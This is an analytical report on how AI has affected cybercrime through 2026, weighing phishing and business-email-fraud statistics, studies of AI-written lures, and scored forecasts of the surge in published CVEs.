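Business email compromise is a better test because it relies on a convincing message to someone who handles money, which fluent AI-written text ought to help criminals produce. Victims reported losing $2.9 billion to it in 2023, $2.8 billion in 2024 and $3.0 billion in 2025. The average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to $123,000 over the same period. Perhaps companies now check payment requests more carefully and AI has only helped criminals keep up, but the losses show no advantage for the attackers.

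The FBI published figures for AI separately for the first time in the 2025 edition:

| | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of the category's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 22,364 | $893m | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30m | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10m | 4.8% |

These figures depend on what victims noticed and chose to mention. The FBI points out that many victims do not realise AI was involved, which lowers the figures. They could also be too high, because the label covers complaints "reporting AI-related information", which could include a conventional fraud that advertised a fictitious AI trading system. About 8,900 of the 22,364 complaints do not appear under any crime type in the FBI's breakdown, so it is hard to know what they describe. One year of data is also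 too little to test for a trend.

Surveys of companies have the same weakness. According to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), more than one in four organisations worldwide reported AI-generated attacks, and AI-driven attacks had risen by 56 per cent in a year. IBM's British figure of 22 per cent is a share of breaches in the headline but a share of organisations in the text. A company cannot tell from the text alone whether a model wrote a well-written fraudulent email, and after several years of news about AI it may be quick to assume so.

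### How much malicious email AI writes

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the email-security company Barracuda, ran AI-text detectors on malicious and unwanted emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. In April 2025, the detectors attributed 51 per cent of the spam to AI, but only 14 per cent of the business email compromise messages. This is probably because spammers need many versions of the same text, while a fraudster posing as the boss may need only two sentences.

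Security vendors' estimates range much more widely. KnowBe4, which sells training against phishing, reported in 2025 that 82.6 per cent of the phishing emails it analysed showed some use of AI. Its competitor Hoxhunt estimated that AI wrote between 0.7 and 4.7 per cent of the phishing emails that got past filters in 2024. Both figures could be accurate, because "some use of AI" may include a single translated or corrected phrase, and emails that get past filters are not a typical sample. Mimecast, citing the 2026 Verizon report, says AI-assisted text in malicious email has doubled compared with previous years, but the increase is hard to interpret without the starting level.

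All of these estimates depend on software that guesses from the wording whether a model wrote a text. The share that a detector flags is a mixture of hits and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

A detector's false-alarm rate affects low estimates of the share of AI-written emails much more than high ones. Suppose that a detector catches 80 per cent of AI-written emails and flags 14 per cent of a sample. The true share is about 16 per cent if the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human emails, but about 6 per cent if it wrongly flags 10 per cent. If it flags 51 per cent of the sample instead, the same two false-alarm rates give true shares of about 63 and 59 per cent.

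The Columbia and Chicago researchers could measure false alarms by checking emails sent before November 2022. Almost nobody could have used a language model to write spam then, so nearly anything the detector flagged was a mistake. This check is weaker for later emails because people's writing changes, and both honest and dishonest writers now use grammar and translation tools that leave similar traces.

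Language background is another source of error. In 2023 researchers at Stanford tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly attributed 61 per cent of them to AI. Many fraudsters also write English as a second language, so detectors may wrongly attribute their messages to AI too. Detectors also miss AI-generated text when it comes from newer models they were not trained on, when a criminal has edited it, or when the message is too short to contain a pattern.

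AI can write a large share of malicious email without creating many extra victims. If a gang replaces a million copied emails with a million generated ones, the AI share goes from zero to 100 per cent but the number of emails stays the same. Filters also judge an email by its sender, its links and the behaviour of the account, which better wording does not change. In the Barracuda data, the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the others, but were no more urgent in tone. The criminals seem to have used AI mainly to improve the wording of emails they were already sending.

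Much of the spam is not phishing. The 51 per cent includes dubious advertisements for products such as diet pills, and hardly anyone is worse off if these are better written than they were in 2022.

### Whether AI-written lures work better

Fred Heiding, a security researcher at Harvard, has led the best-known experiments. In the first, in 2023, he and his colleagues sent emails to 112 volunteers and recorded who clicked. They compared generic phishing emails with emails written by GPT-4, emails written by people using the V-Triad (a set of rules for exploiting the recipient's habits and expectations), and emails written using both GPT-4 and the V-Triad.

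In 2024 the same researchers repeated the exercise with 101 participants and newer models. This time a tool searched the web for information about each person, built a profile and wrote a personalized email by itself. Human experts wrote the emails for one comparison group, and for another a person could correct the tool's work.

| Who wrote the email | Clicked, 2023 | Clicked, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
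| Generic phishing email (control group) | 19–28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

AI-written phishing emails went from far less effective than those written by experts to equally effective in about a year. This result is more important than the more widely quoted one, that AI-written emails got four and a half times as many clicks as the control emails. The AI emails were personalised and the control emails were generic, so that comparison mostly measures the effect of personalisation, and people who personalised their emails did just as well.

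The groups were also small, with about 25 people each if the team split the participants evenly. The result was 54 per cent in both, but with so few people the true difference between AI and the experts could be as much as 28 percentage points in either direction. A much larger trial supports the finding of rough parity. Over 11 months at a university with about 9,000 staff, emails written by a language model that appeared to come from inside the organisation did about as well as those by communications professionals.

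In 2025 Heiding and the news agency Reuters ran a trial in which 108 older volunteers received phishing emails written by several companies' chatbots. About 11 per cent clicked. The trial had no comparison group that received human-written emails, so it shows that publicly available chatbots would help to write a working scam, but not that they write better ones than people do.

AI mainly lowers the cost of phishing. The tool in the 2024 trial gathered accurate and useful information about 88 per cent of its targets, work that used to take an expert's time. Heiding and his colleagues calculated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences. If criminals have adopted such tools, personalised emails should be replacing generic ones in large numbers. Nobody publishes a count of personalised phishing emails, so the public figures can't confirm this shift.

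Companies that sell anti-phishing training have much larger samples because they send simulated attacks to their customers' employees all year round. Hoxhunt, one such company, used these simulations to compare an AI agent with its own human specialists. The agent's emails were 31 per cent less effective than the humans' in 2023, 10 per cent less effective in late 2024 and 24 per cent more effective in March 2025. The trend is consistent with Heiding's results, but such figures are hard to trust for several reasons.

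- The company picks the lures, and the choice matters enormously. In an eight-month study of 19,500 employees at the University of California San Diego's health system, the share who fell for a simulated email ranged from 1.8 per cent for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8 per cent for one about holiday policy. A comparison between AI and people can easily turn on which of them got the better subject.
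- A simulated email usually bypasses the customer's filters, so it measures what happens after delivery and not whether a real email would have arrived.
- The company sells the remedy for the danger it is measuring, and decides which results to publish.

Verizon's finding on phone-based lures also comes from simulations, in which the median rate at which people fell for voice and text lures was 40 per cent higher than for email. Ucar, who runs a training company, gives the underlying rates as 2 per cent and 1.4 per cent, a difference of about six people in a thousand. Verizon had only 35 phone or text campaigns. The finding is consistent with attackers' move to the phone, but it compares channels and does not show an effect of AI.

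Click rates of 1 or 2 per cent in phishing simulations are also compatible with Heiding's 54 per cent. The simulations go to whole workforces, often with generic text, and many employees have learned to expect them. Heiding's volunteers each received an email about their own work or interests.

### A weaker case than for vulnerabilities

The five tests that give a fairly clear answer for the number of published CVEs give a much poorer one here.

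| | Timing | Break in the trend | Pattern across places or groups | Labels | Left after other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing attacks | Record quarter just after ChatGPT, then a fall | None | Mixed: Europe up, Japan down for months | None | Little or nothing |
| Share of break-ins | Email down, voice up in 2025 | Yes, at Mandiant only | Companies disagree | None for cloned voices | Little or nothing |
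| Money lost | Growth began earlier | None | Business email fraud flat | One year of victims' reports | Unclear |
| AI-written email | Rise after ChatGPT | Yes | More in spam than in targeted fraud | Detectors' estimates | Most of it |

Of these four measures, only the AI-written share of email passes most of the tests, and it reflects criminals' use of AI, not the harm they do. The number of published CVEs also passes most of them, but the counts of phishing attacks, break-ins and losses do not.

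A plausible reason for the difference is that finding a serious flaw in a browser used to require a scarce skill, which the models of 2026 supply, while many people could already write a passable phishing email. A phisher also needs an address that filters will accept, a website that stays up for a few hours, and a way to collect the money. Scripted Sparrow, for example, controls a large network of accounts belonging to money mules, people who receive stolen funds and pass them on, and a language model does not provide such accounts. If these needs are what limit phishing, easier writing would raise the share of emails written with AI long before it changed the number of victims.

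The figures are worst at recording the kind of fraud that AI should help most, which weakens the argument. A gang that sends 200 carefully researched emails, all leading to one website, adds one attack to APWG's count. If three people pay and one tells the FBI, the FBI's count rises by one complaint, which most likely doesn't mention AI. Targeted fraud could therefore be increasing moderately without any of these series showing it.

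## What was predicted and what happened

Many predictions about AI and hacking, such as "attacks will become more sophisticated", are too vague to check. A forecast is worth scoring if it gives a date and a number, or at least makes a claim that a published figure could contradict. Forecasts of the annual CVE total meet this standard best, and almost all of those for 2026 were far too low.

### Forecasts of the 2026 total

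FIRST, the association of incident-response teams, forecasts the number of CVEs each year. It expected 41,000 to 50,000 for 2025, according to BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025* (2025). CNAs published 47,801 that year.

FIRST used a new statistical model for its 2026 forecast. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) gives a median of 59,427 and a 90 per cent range of 30,012 to 117,673. But Gamblin, who works on FIRST's forecasts, gives the February forecast as 43,757 on his page and measures the year's growth against that figure.

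FIRST published a forecast of 59,427 CVEs for 2026. Its press release, which appears in DRJ's *FIRST Releases 2026 Vulnerability Report, Projecting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (2026), gives the median as about 59,000 and predicts that the total will pass 50,000 for the first time. Gamblin's figure of 43,757 would have been 8 per cent lower than the 2025 total. It is the sum of twelve monthly projections from a model trained on the counts from 2024 and 2025, so it probably comes from a separate monthly model that FIRST did not use for its headline forecast.

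How far CVE publications exceeded the forecast from January to April depends on the baseline. Gamblin found that they were 46 per cent above forecast. If FIRST's annual forecast of 59,427 is spread over the year in the same proportions as Gamblin's monthly figures, it gives about 18,800 for those four months. CNAs published only 8 per cent more than that, so FIRST's forecast was still close in April. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports both the 46 per cent overshoot and a revision from 59,427 to about 66,000, an increase of only 11 per cent. The two percentages differ because they start from different baselines.

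Two other forecasts were higher. Two weeks before the Mythos Preview announcement, Grimes (2026) predicted more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities for the year in *100,000+ New Vulnerabilities This Year and Most Will Be Zero-Days Exploited Faster*, a blog post for the security-training company KnowBe4. In September, Greig reported that experts projected 96,000.

| Made in 2026 | Forecast | Total for the year | When the actual total passed it |
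|---|---|---|---|
| February | Gamblin's baseline | 43,757 | Late July |
| February | FIRST, median | 59,427 | Early September |
| February | FIRST, top of the 90% range | 117,673 | Not by 30 November |
| March | Grimes | Over 100,000 | About 20 November |
| May | Gamblin | 65,632 | Mid-September |
| June | FIRST, revised | About 66,000 | Mid-September |
| September | Experts cited by Greig | 96,000 | Mid-November |

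The dates come from Epoch AI's monthly counts and assume that CNAs published evenly within each month.

The year's total was 106,057 CVEs at the end of November, still within FIRST's predicted range, but it will probably exceed that range by the end of December. Another 11,616 CVEs would take it past the top, so December's count would have to be a third below November's for the total to stay within the range.

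The top of FIRST's forecast range is 1.98 times the median, and the median is 1.98 times the bottom. If the forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, FIRST gave about a 10 per cent chance of a total above 100,000. If December is as busy as November, the year's total would be about 123,000. On the same assumption about the forecast, the chance of a total at least that high was about 4 per cent.

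FIRST deserves some credit for giving a wide range and for saying in February that 70,000 to 100,000 was "entirely possible". But a range from a 37 per cent fall to a 146 per cent rise is little help to a security manager deciding how many people to hire.

### Why models fitted to the past missed the break

Gamblin's 65,632 came from exponential smoothing, a standard way to forecast a series from its own history. In its simplest form, the method keeps a running estimate of the current level and corrects it with each new count:

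new level = a × latest count + (1 − a) × previous level

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the estimate follow recent counts more closely. Fuller versions of the method estimate a trend and a seasonal pattern in the same way. The forecast then carries the level and trend forward.

Gamblin fitted his model to daily CVE counts from January 2020 to April 2026. It projected between 5,326 and 6,143 CVEs for each month from May to December, close to the monthly average for March and April. In effect, the model treated the spring rise as a step up to a new, stable level. It projected 5,784 CVEs for October, but CNAs published 17,001.

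That was a reasonable reading of the history, which included only a few weeks in which anyone had used Mythos Preview or a comparable model. A smoothing model has no input for a new tool, the number of people with access to it or the reports waiting in a queue. Gamblin correctly expected AI-assisted auditing to become "structurally significant" in the second half of 2026, but his model could not take that into account. He also expected growth to level off once GitHub had finished its backfilling, which agreed with the model but was wrong.

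Better information was available, since private reports to GitHub had risen more than fivefold between January and May, and a report has to arrive before a CVE can follow. FIRST's June revision also used data only up to April, although May's total was known by the time the revision appeared and was 28 per cent above Gamblin's projection for that month.

The forecast of 96,000 seems to have had a simpler flaw, which is that it gave too little weight to the faster rate of publication in summer. Greig reports it next to the statement that CNAs had already published more than 67,000 CVEs, a total they reached around 20 September. Extending the year's average daily rate from that date gives 93,000 for the full year, but that average includes a slow winter. Extending August's rate instead, with no further increase, gives about 107,000.

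A forecast based on past trends works while the causes of growth stay the same, as they did in 2025. Such a model could not have predicted when a breakthrough in AI would happen, but its users could have updated it every month and checked whether its errors were all in the same direction. From May onwards, the errors were all in the same direction and grew every month.

Grimes predicted the total correctly by reasoning about causes. He expected AI to find flaws that people had missed in thoroughly examined code, and it did at Mozilla and other vendors. However, the first reason he gave was the growth of AI-written code, and there is little sign that this drove the 2026 total.

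Grimes's claim that most of the new flaws would be zero-days was badly wrong. Google's average implies about 88 zero-days from January to August, or about one in 650 of the 56,911 CVEs that CNAs published in those months. Grimes wrote that over 67 per cent of all announced vulnerabilities were zero-days, but a share that large fits only the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. AlgeriaTech made the same mistake with its 28.3 per cent. Grimes defines a zero-day by active exploitation. The prediction would be trivially true under the looser definition some researchers use, which covers any newly found flaw.

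### The British assessments

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published two assessments of AI and hacking. Both use probability terms from a scale for British intelligence assessments, on which "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 per cent and "almost certain" at least 95 per cent.

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the NCSC in January 2024, covers the following two years. It rates how much AI would help each type of attacker at each stage of an attack. The NCSC expected novices to gain most in phishing and other deception, and nobody to gain much in moving around inside a network. It thought more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025.

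The order of these ratings has held up well. Spammers adopted AI quickly, and by 2024 an AI tool had matched human experts at writing phishing lures in a small trial. The attackers Anthropic caught misusing Claude rarely used it to move around inside a network.

The NCSC's boldest claim, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years, is harder to score. Counts of phishing attacks stayed flat through 2024 and 2025, and reported losses grew more slowly than before ChatGPT. The NCSC proposed its own test, that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers have harnessed AI. That test is too easy to pass, because recorded attacks also increase when criminals find new channels or victims report more.

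The NCSC also assumed that no breakthrough in transformative AI would occur during the two-year period, and advised keeping this under review. The period ended in January 2026, before the strongest models appeared, so little happened to challenge the assumption.

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged that AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development would highly likely be the most significant development. This was the best early prediction of those covered here, made eleven months before the Mythos Preview announcement. But the NCSC mainly considered attackers' use of AI. It expected AI to help owners and developers secure their systems, but did not predict that defenders' discoveries would multiply the number of published flaws.

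The NCSC wrote that the time from disclosure to exploitation had shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. This forecast remains unproven. Pogorelec's report that 71 per cent of exploitation begins within a week fits it, but the small sample and the earlier figures leave it unclear whether AI changed anything.

The NCSC thought fully automated, end-to-end "advanced" attacks unlikely by 2027, giving them a probability of 25 to 35 per cent, and wrote that skilled people would still need to be involved. In November 2026 Google described a system that found and exploited flaws in websites without human involvement. Its attacks may not count as "advanced", because it worked from published patches and attacked web applications. Even if they do count, events with that probability should happen about one time in three, so a single miss is weak evidence about the NCSC's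 judgement.

### Warnings and doubts after Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent software updates. ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026) attributes the warning to the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse. His prediction came true in June, when Microsoft's releases began to break records.

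Others expected attackers to exploit the new flaws on a large scale. Rosendahl collected some of the names people gave the predicted disaster, including "Vulnpocalypse", "Bugmageddon" and "Breachpocalypse". Few of these warnings came with a number or a date, which makes them hard to refute. A fair test is whether exploitation grew as fast as publication, and by the end of September it had not. Published CVEs were up 105 per cent year on year, while additions to CISA's catalogue were up 37 per cent, after a rise of about 30 per cent the year before.

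Rosendahl also found that 29 per cent of the 2026 flaws in the catalogue had been added on the day they were published, a rough sign of zero-day attacks. That was two percentage points more than in 2025. Google's count of exploited flaws grew faster than CISA's. Woollacott puts the rise at almost 100 per cent, but the monthly averages imply about two thirds, perhaps because the comparison periods differ.

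Reports of a surge in discovery were often used to support the warnings about attacks. In July Carrier Management wrote that the record numbers of bugs at Microsoft and Google lent credence to warnings from governments and security firms. Those numbers supported the prediction of a wave of patches, but they had little bearing on whether attackers would use the flaws.

One of the sceptics' two arguments was that AI's findings were mostly worthless, and in 2025 this was largely true. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), the maintainer of curl, describes how reports with invented functions and fabricated crashes led him to end the project's bug bounty on 1 February 2026. The reports returned in large numbers later in 2026, but most were good. *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from the Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit that runs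 the web-certificate service Let's Encrypt, dates the same change to early 2026. It notes that models still often misjudge severity, but that there is probably a real bug behind a report.

The evidence for this argument went out of date within months, at about the time many people were repeating it. Kjoelen's conclusion in May that the AI-driven flood had not arrived went out of date just as quickly.

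The other argument was that the flaws AI found did not lead to attacks. The Next Web wrote in July that exploitation "never followed discovery", and CyberScoop reported in a headline that the threat level had not changed. Both drew on VulnCheck's data up to June. Garrity himself was more careful, calling AI discovery overhyped relative to the evidence "available today". The argument still holds for exploitation in the first half of the year, but anyone who took it as a forecast for the second half would not have expected CISA's additions to double from August.

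FIRST's June revision also predicted, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, that teams maintaining code should expect roughly twice the work, while teams patching live systems could expect a steady load until the end of the year. According to APNIC's summary, FIRST reasoned that vendors were fixing more flaws in each release without releasing more often. A company that installs Microsoft's monthly update may do similar work whether it contains 100 fixes or 1,400. But Oracle had already added monthly releases in May, and in October government websites and the game store GOG had to go offline while their operators patched the PHP flaws. Nobody publishes a measure of the total load, so the forecast can't be checked properly.

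### The scores

| Date | Who | Prediction | Score by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | NCSC | AI helps most with deception; advanced uses unlikely before 2025 | Right |
| January 2024 | NCSC | More attacks, with more impact, within two years because of AI | Unproven |
| May 2025 | NCSC | Finding and exploiting flaws becomes AI's most significant use | Right, and early |
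| May 2025 | NCSC | Time to exploitation shrinks further by 2027 | Unproven |
| May 2025 | NCSC | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 | In doubt |
| February 2026 | FIRST | Median of 59,427 CVEs | Far too low |
| March 2026 | Grimes | Over 100,000 CVEs | Right, and early |
| March 2026 | Grimes | Most of them zero-days | Wrong by a factor of about 300 |
| April 2026 | NCSC | A wave of patches | Right |
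| April 2026 | Various | Mass exploitation | Wrong by June; a smaller rise from August |
| May 2026 | Gamblin | 65,632 CVEs | Far too low |
| May 2026 | Gamblin | Extra volume adds little risk | Mostly right so far |
| June 2026 | FIRST | Steady load for teams patching live systems | Unmeasured |
| July 2026 | Garrity | AI discovery overhyped | Right on attacks to June, late on volume |
| September 2026 | Cited by Greig | 96,000 CVEs | Too low within two months |

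Forecasters tended either to overstate the harm from software flaws or to underestimate the number of flaws, and Grimes and Gamblin are the clearest examples. Grimes foresaw the growth in flaws but overstated the harm, because he reasoned that many more flaws would lead to many more attacks. Gamblin argued that the number of flaws is a poor guide to risk, which has mostly held up so far, but he underestimated the growth because he attributed most of it to cataloguing and expected it to level off. Finding flaws and attacking with them are done by different people for different reasons, and in 2026 they grew at very different speeds.

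The forecasters who relied on trends made each new forecast higher than the last, but each was too low soon after it appeared.

This list is a biased sample of what people predicted, because commentators repeat forecasts that are dramatic or that came true and rarely revisit others, such as a March 2026 blog post that predicted 58,000 CVEs. FIRST's range implied about a one-in-ten chance that the total would exceed 100,000. If ten people each made a different, independent prediction with a one-in-ten chance of coming true, the probability that at least one comes true would be about 65 per cent. Grimes's success is therefore modest evidence of skill, although his reasons were partly sound.

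Incentives also affect the sample. KnowBe4 sells protection against the threats that Grimes describes, and VulnCheck sells data that help customers decide which flaws to ignore. Official agencies have a reason to err towards warning, because they face worse consequences for failing to warn of a disaster than for warning too often.

### Updating on the 2026 figures

It is not yet clear whether exploitation will catch up with discovery. The lag hypothesis is that attackers will exploit the new flaws in rough proportion to their number, but will need months to do so. The capacity hypothesis is that exploitation depends mainly on how many attackers there are and how much time they have, so extra flaws make little difference.

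Bayes' rule can be used to weigh them. The odds after a finding equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of that finding under one hypothesis and divided by its probability under the other. The probabilities below are illustrative judgements. Each is estimated taking the findings above it as given, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

| Finding | If lag | If capacity | Ratio |
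|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited within 31 days stayed near 200 in the first half of 2026 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| CISA's additions doubled from August to November | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Additions for Microsoft hardly rose | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 |
| All three | 0.12 | 0.144 | 0.83 |

For someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely in April, VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year lower the probability of the lag hypothesis from 50 to 47 per cent. Both hypotheses predict a flat count by June, so the figures are only weak evidence for the sceptics, although many people treated them as a vindication.

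The doubling of CISA's additions then raises the probability to 69 per cent. Such a doubling is much more likely if attackers are starting to work through the new flaws, although a busy season or CISA's new nomination form could also have caused it. Microsoft's figures lower the probability to 45 per cent, because Microsoft had one of the largest increases in flaws and should have had many more entries if attackers were working through them.

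Together, the three findings barely change the odds. Someone who began at 20 per cent for the lag hypothesis would end at 17, and someone who began at 80 would end at 77. The result is sensitive to the Microsoft figure. If that finding has a probability of 0.4 under the lag hypothesis instead of 0.3, because companies may take longer to notice attacks on Windows, someone who began at 50 per cent would end at 53.

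VulnCheck's count of early exploitations for the second half of 2026 should be more informative. If a count of 300 or more has a probability of 0.6 under the lag hypothesis and 0.15 under the capacity hypothesis, it would raise the probability of lag from 45 to 77 per cent. If a count below 250 has a probability of 0.2 under lag and 0.65 under capacity, it would lower the probability of lag to about 20 per cent.

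A third possibility is that AI is directly increasing attackers' capacity, so that they exploit more flaws in the products they already prefer. If the three findings have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8 under this hypothesis, it predicts them more than twice as well as either of the others. It deserves a lower starting probability because it is easy to devise an explanation that fits known figures. If it starts at 20 per cent and the others at 40 each, it ends at 38 per cent and the other two, capacity and lag, end at 34 and 28, so no hypothesis is clearly ahead.

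### Will the surge peak?

Cisco Talos argues that the rise in software flaws found with AI will be temporary. Hinton reports that Talos compares them with format-string flaws, in which a program treats text from a user as formatting instructions. Researchers recognised format-string flaws as a new class in 2000, found more of them each year until 2005, and then found fewer. Dontje expects AI-found flaws to follow a similar curve, because the AI models are working through a backlog of old code and developers can use the same models to check new code before release.

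WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, a post by Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, makes a similar case. It argues that no number of people could search all the software of the past 30 years for vulnerabilities, but AI might eventually do so. After that, new discoveries would depend on better models. Anscombe admits this optimism may be misplaced.

The figures offer some support. The monthly total grew by only 1 per cent in November, and the number of critical flaws fell between August and November.

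The comparison with format strings is imperfect because those flaws were one kind of mistake, with a recognisable pattern that a compiler (the program that turns source code into software) can warn about. AI models find many kinds of flaw, and what they find depends on how capable they are. Format-string discoveries also took five years to peak. On that timetable, the surge of 2026 would peak around 2031.

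Anscombe's own article contains evidence against an early peak. Yan Shoshitaishvili and his students at Arizona State University compared methods of finding flaws in the Linux kernel, where Mythos had reportedly found 479. The students found about 300 with older GPT models, about 600 after giving three such models a workflow like the one in Mythos, and about 1,000 after training them on the properties of known flaws. Some of these may turn out to be false or minor, because the team found flaws faster than it could research and report them. Even so, the count more than tripled without a new generation of models, so another method may still find many flaws in a program after one method stops finding them.

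A peak in the published total is also hard to interpret because publication depends on human capacity. FIRST has observed that a dip in CVEs often means people were on holiday or ill, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic had about 28,000 unreviewed candidates in November. If CNAs and maintainers are already processing as many flaws as they can, the monthly total will level off even though many flaws remain.

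Stenberg wrote in October that the rate of reports to curl, one of the most closely examined projects in the world, was not slowing down. Some of the reports are duplicates, because several people run the same tools on the same code. The steady rate is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that many vulnerabilities remain to be found.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the web security company Cloudflare, expects a couple of years in which "every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling". TechSpot's *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) reports that his company already knows of more severe flaws in critical software. The article also cites an estimate by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that nearly a quarter of all known security flaws were discovered in 2026. Decades of human searching had clearly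 missed many flaws, though the estimate doesn't show how many remain.

The timing is so uncertain because it depends on how quickly better models and workflows bring more flaws within reach. Suppose that current models can find 200,000 undiscovered flaws and that CNAs publish 17,000 a month. With no additions, the stock would run out in about a year. If a better model or workflow brought another 70,000 within reach every four months, that would add 17,500 a month, and the stock would not shrink. Flaws in newly written code would add to the total unless developers removed them before release.

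Google's analysts expect AI-assisted discovery and exploitation to keep growing in the short to medium term. Talos may still be right about the long run, since old code is finite and checking new code before release is becoming easier. The best sign of a real peak would be a fall in the monthly CVE total together with a shrinking queue of unreviewed reports. If the total falls while the queue keeps growing, reviewers are falling behind and the flaws remain.
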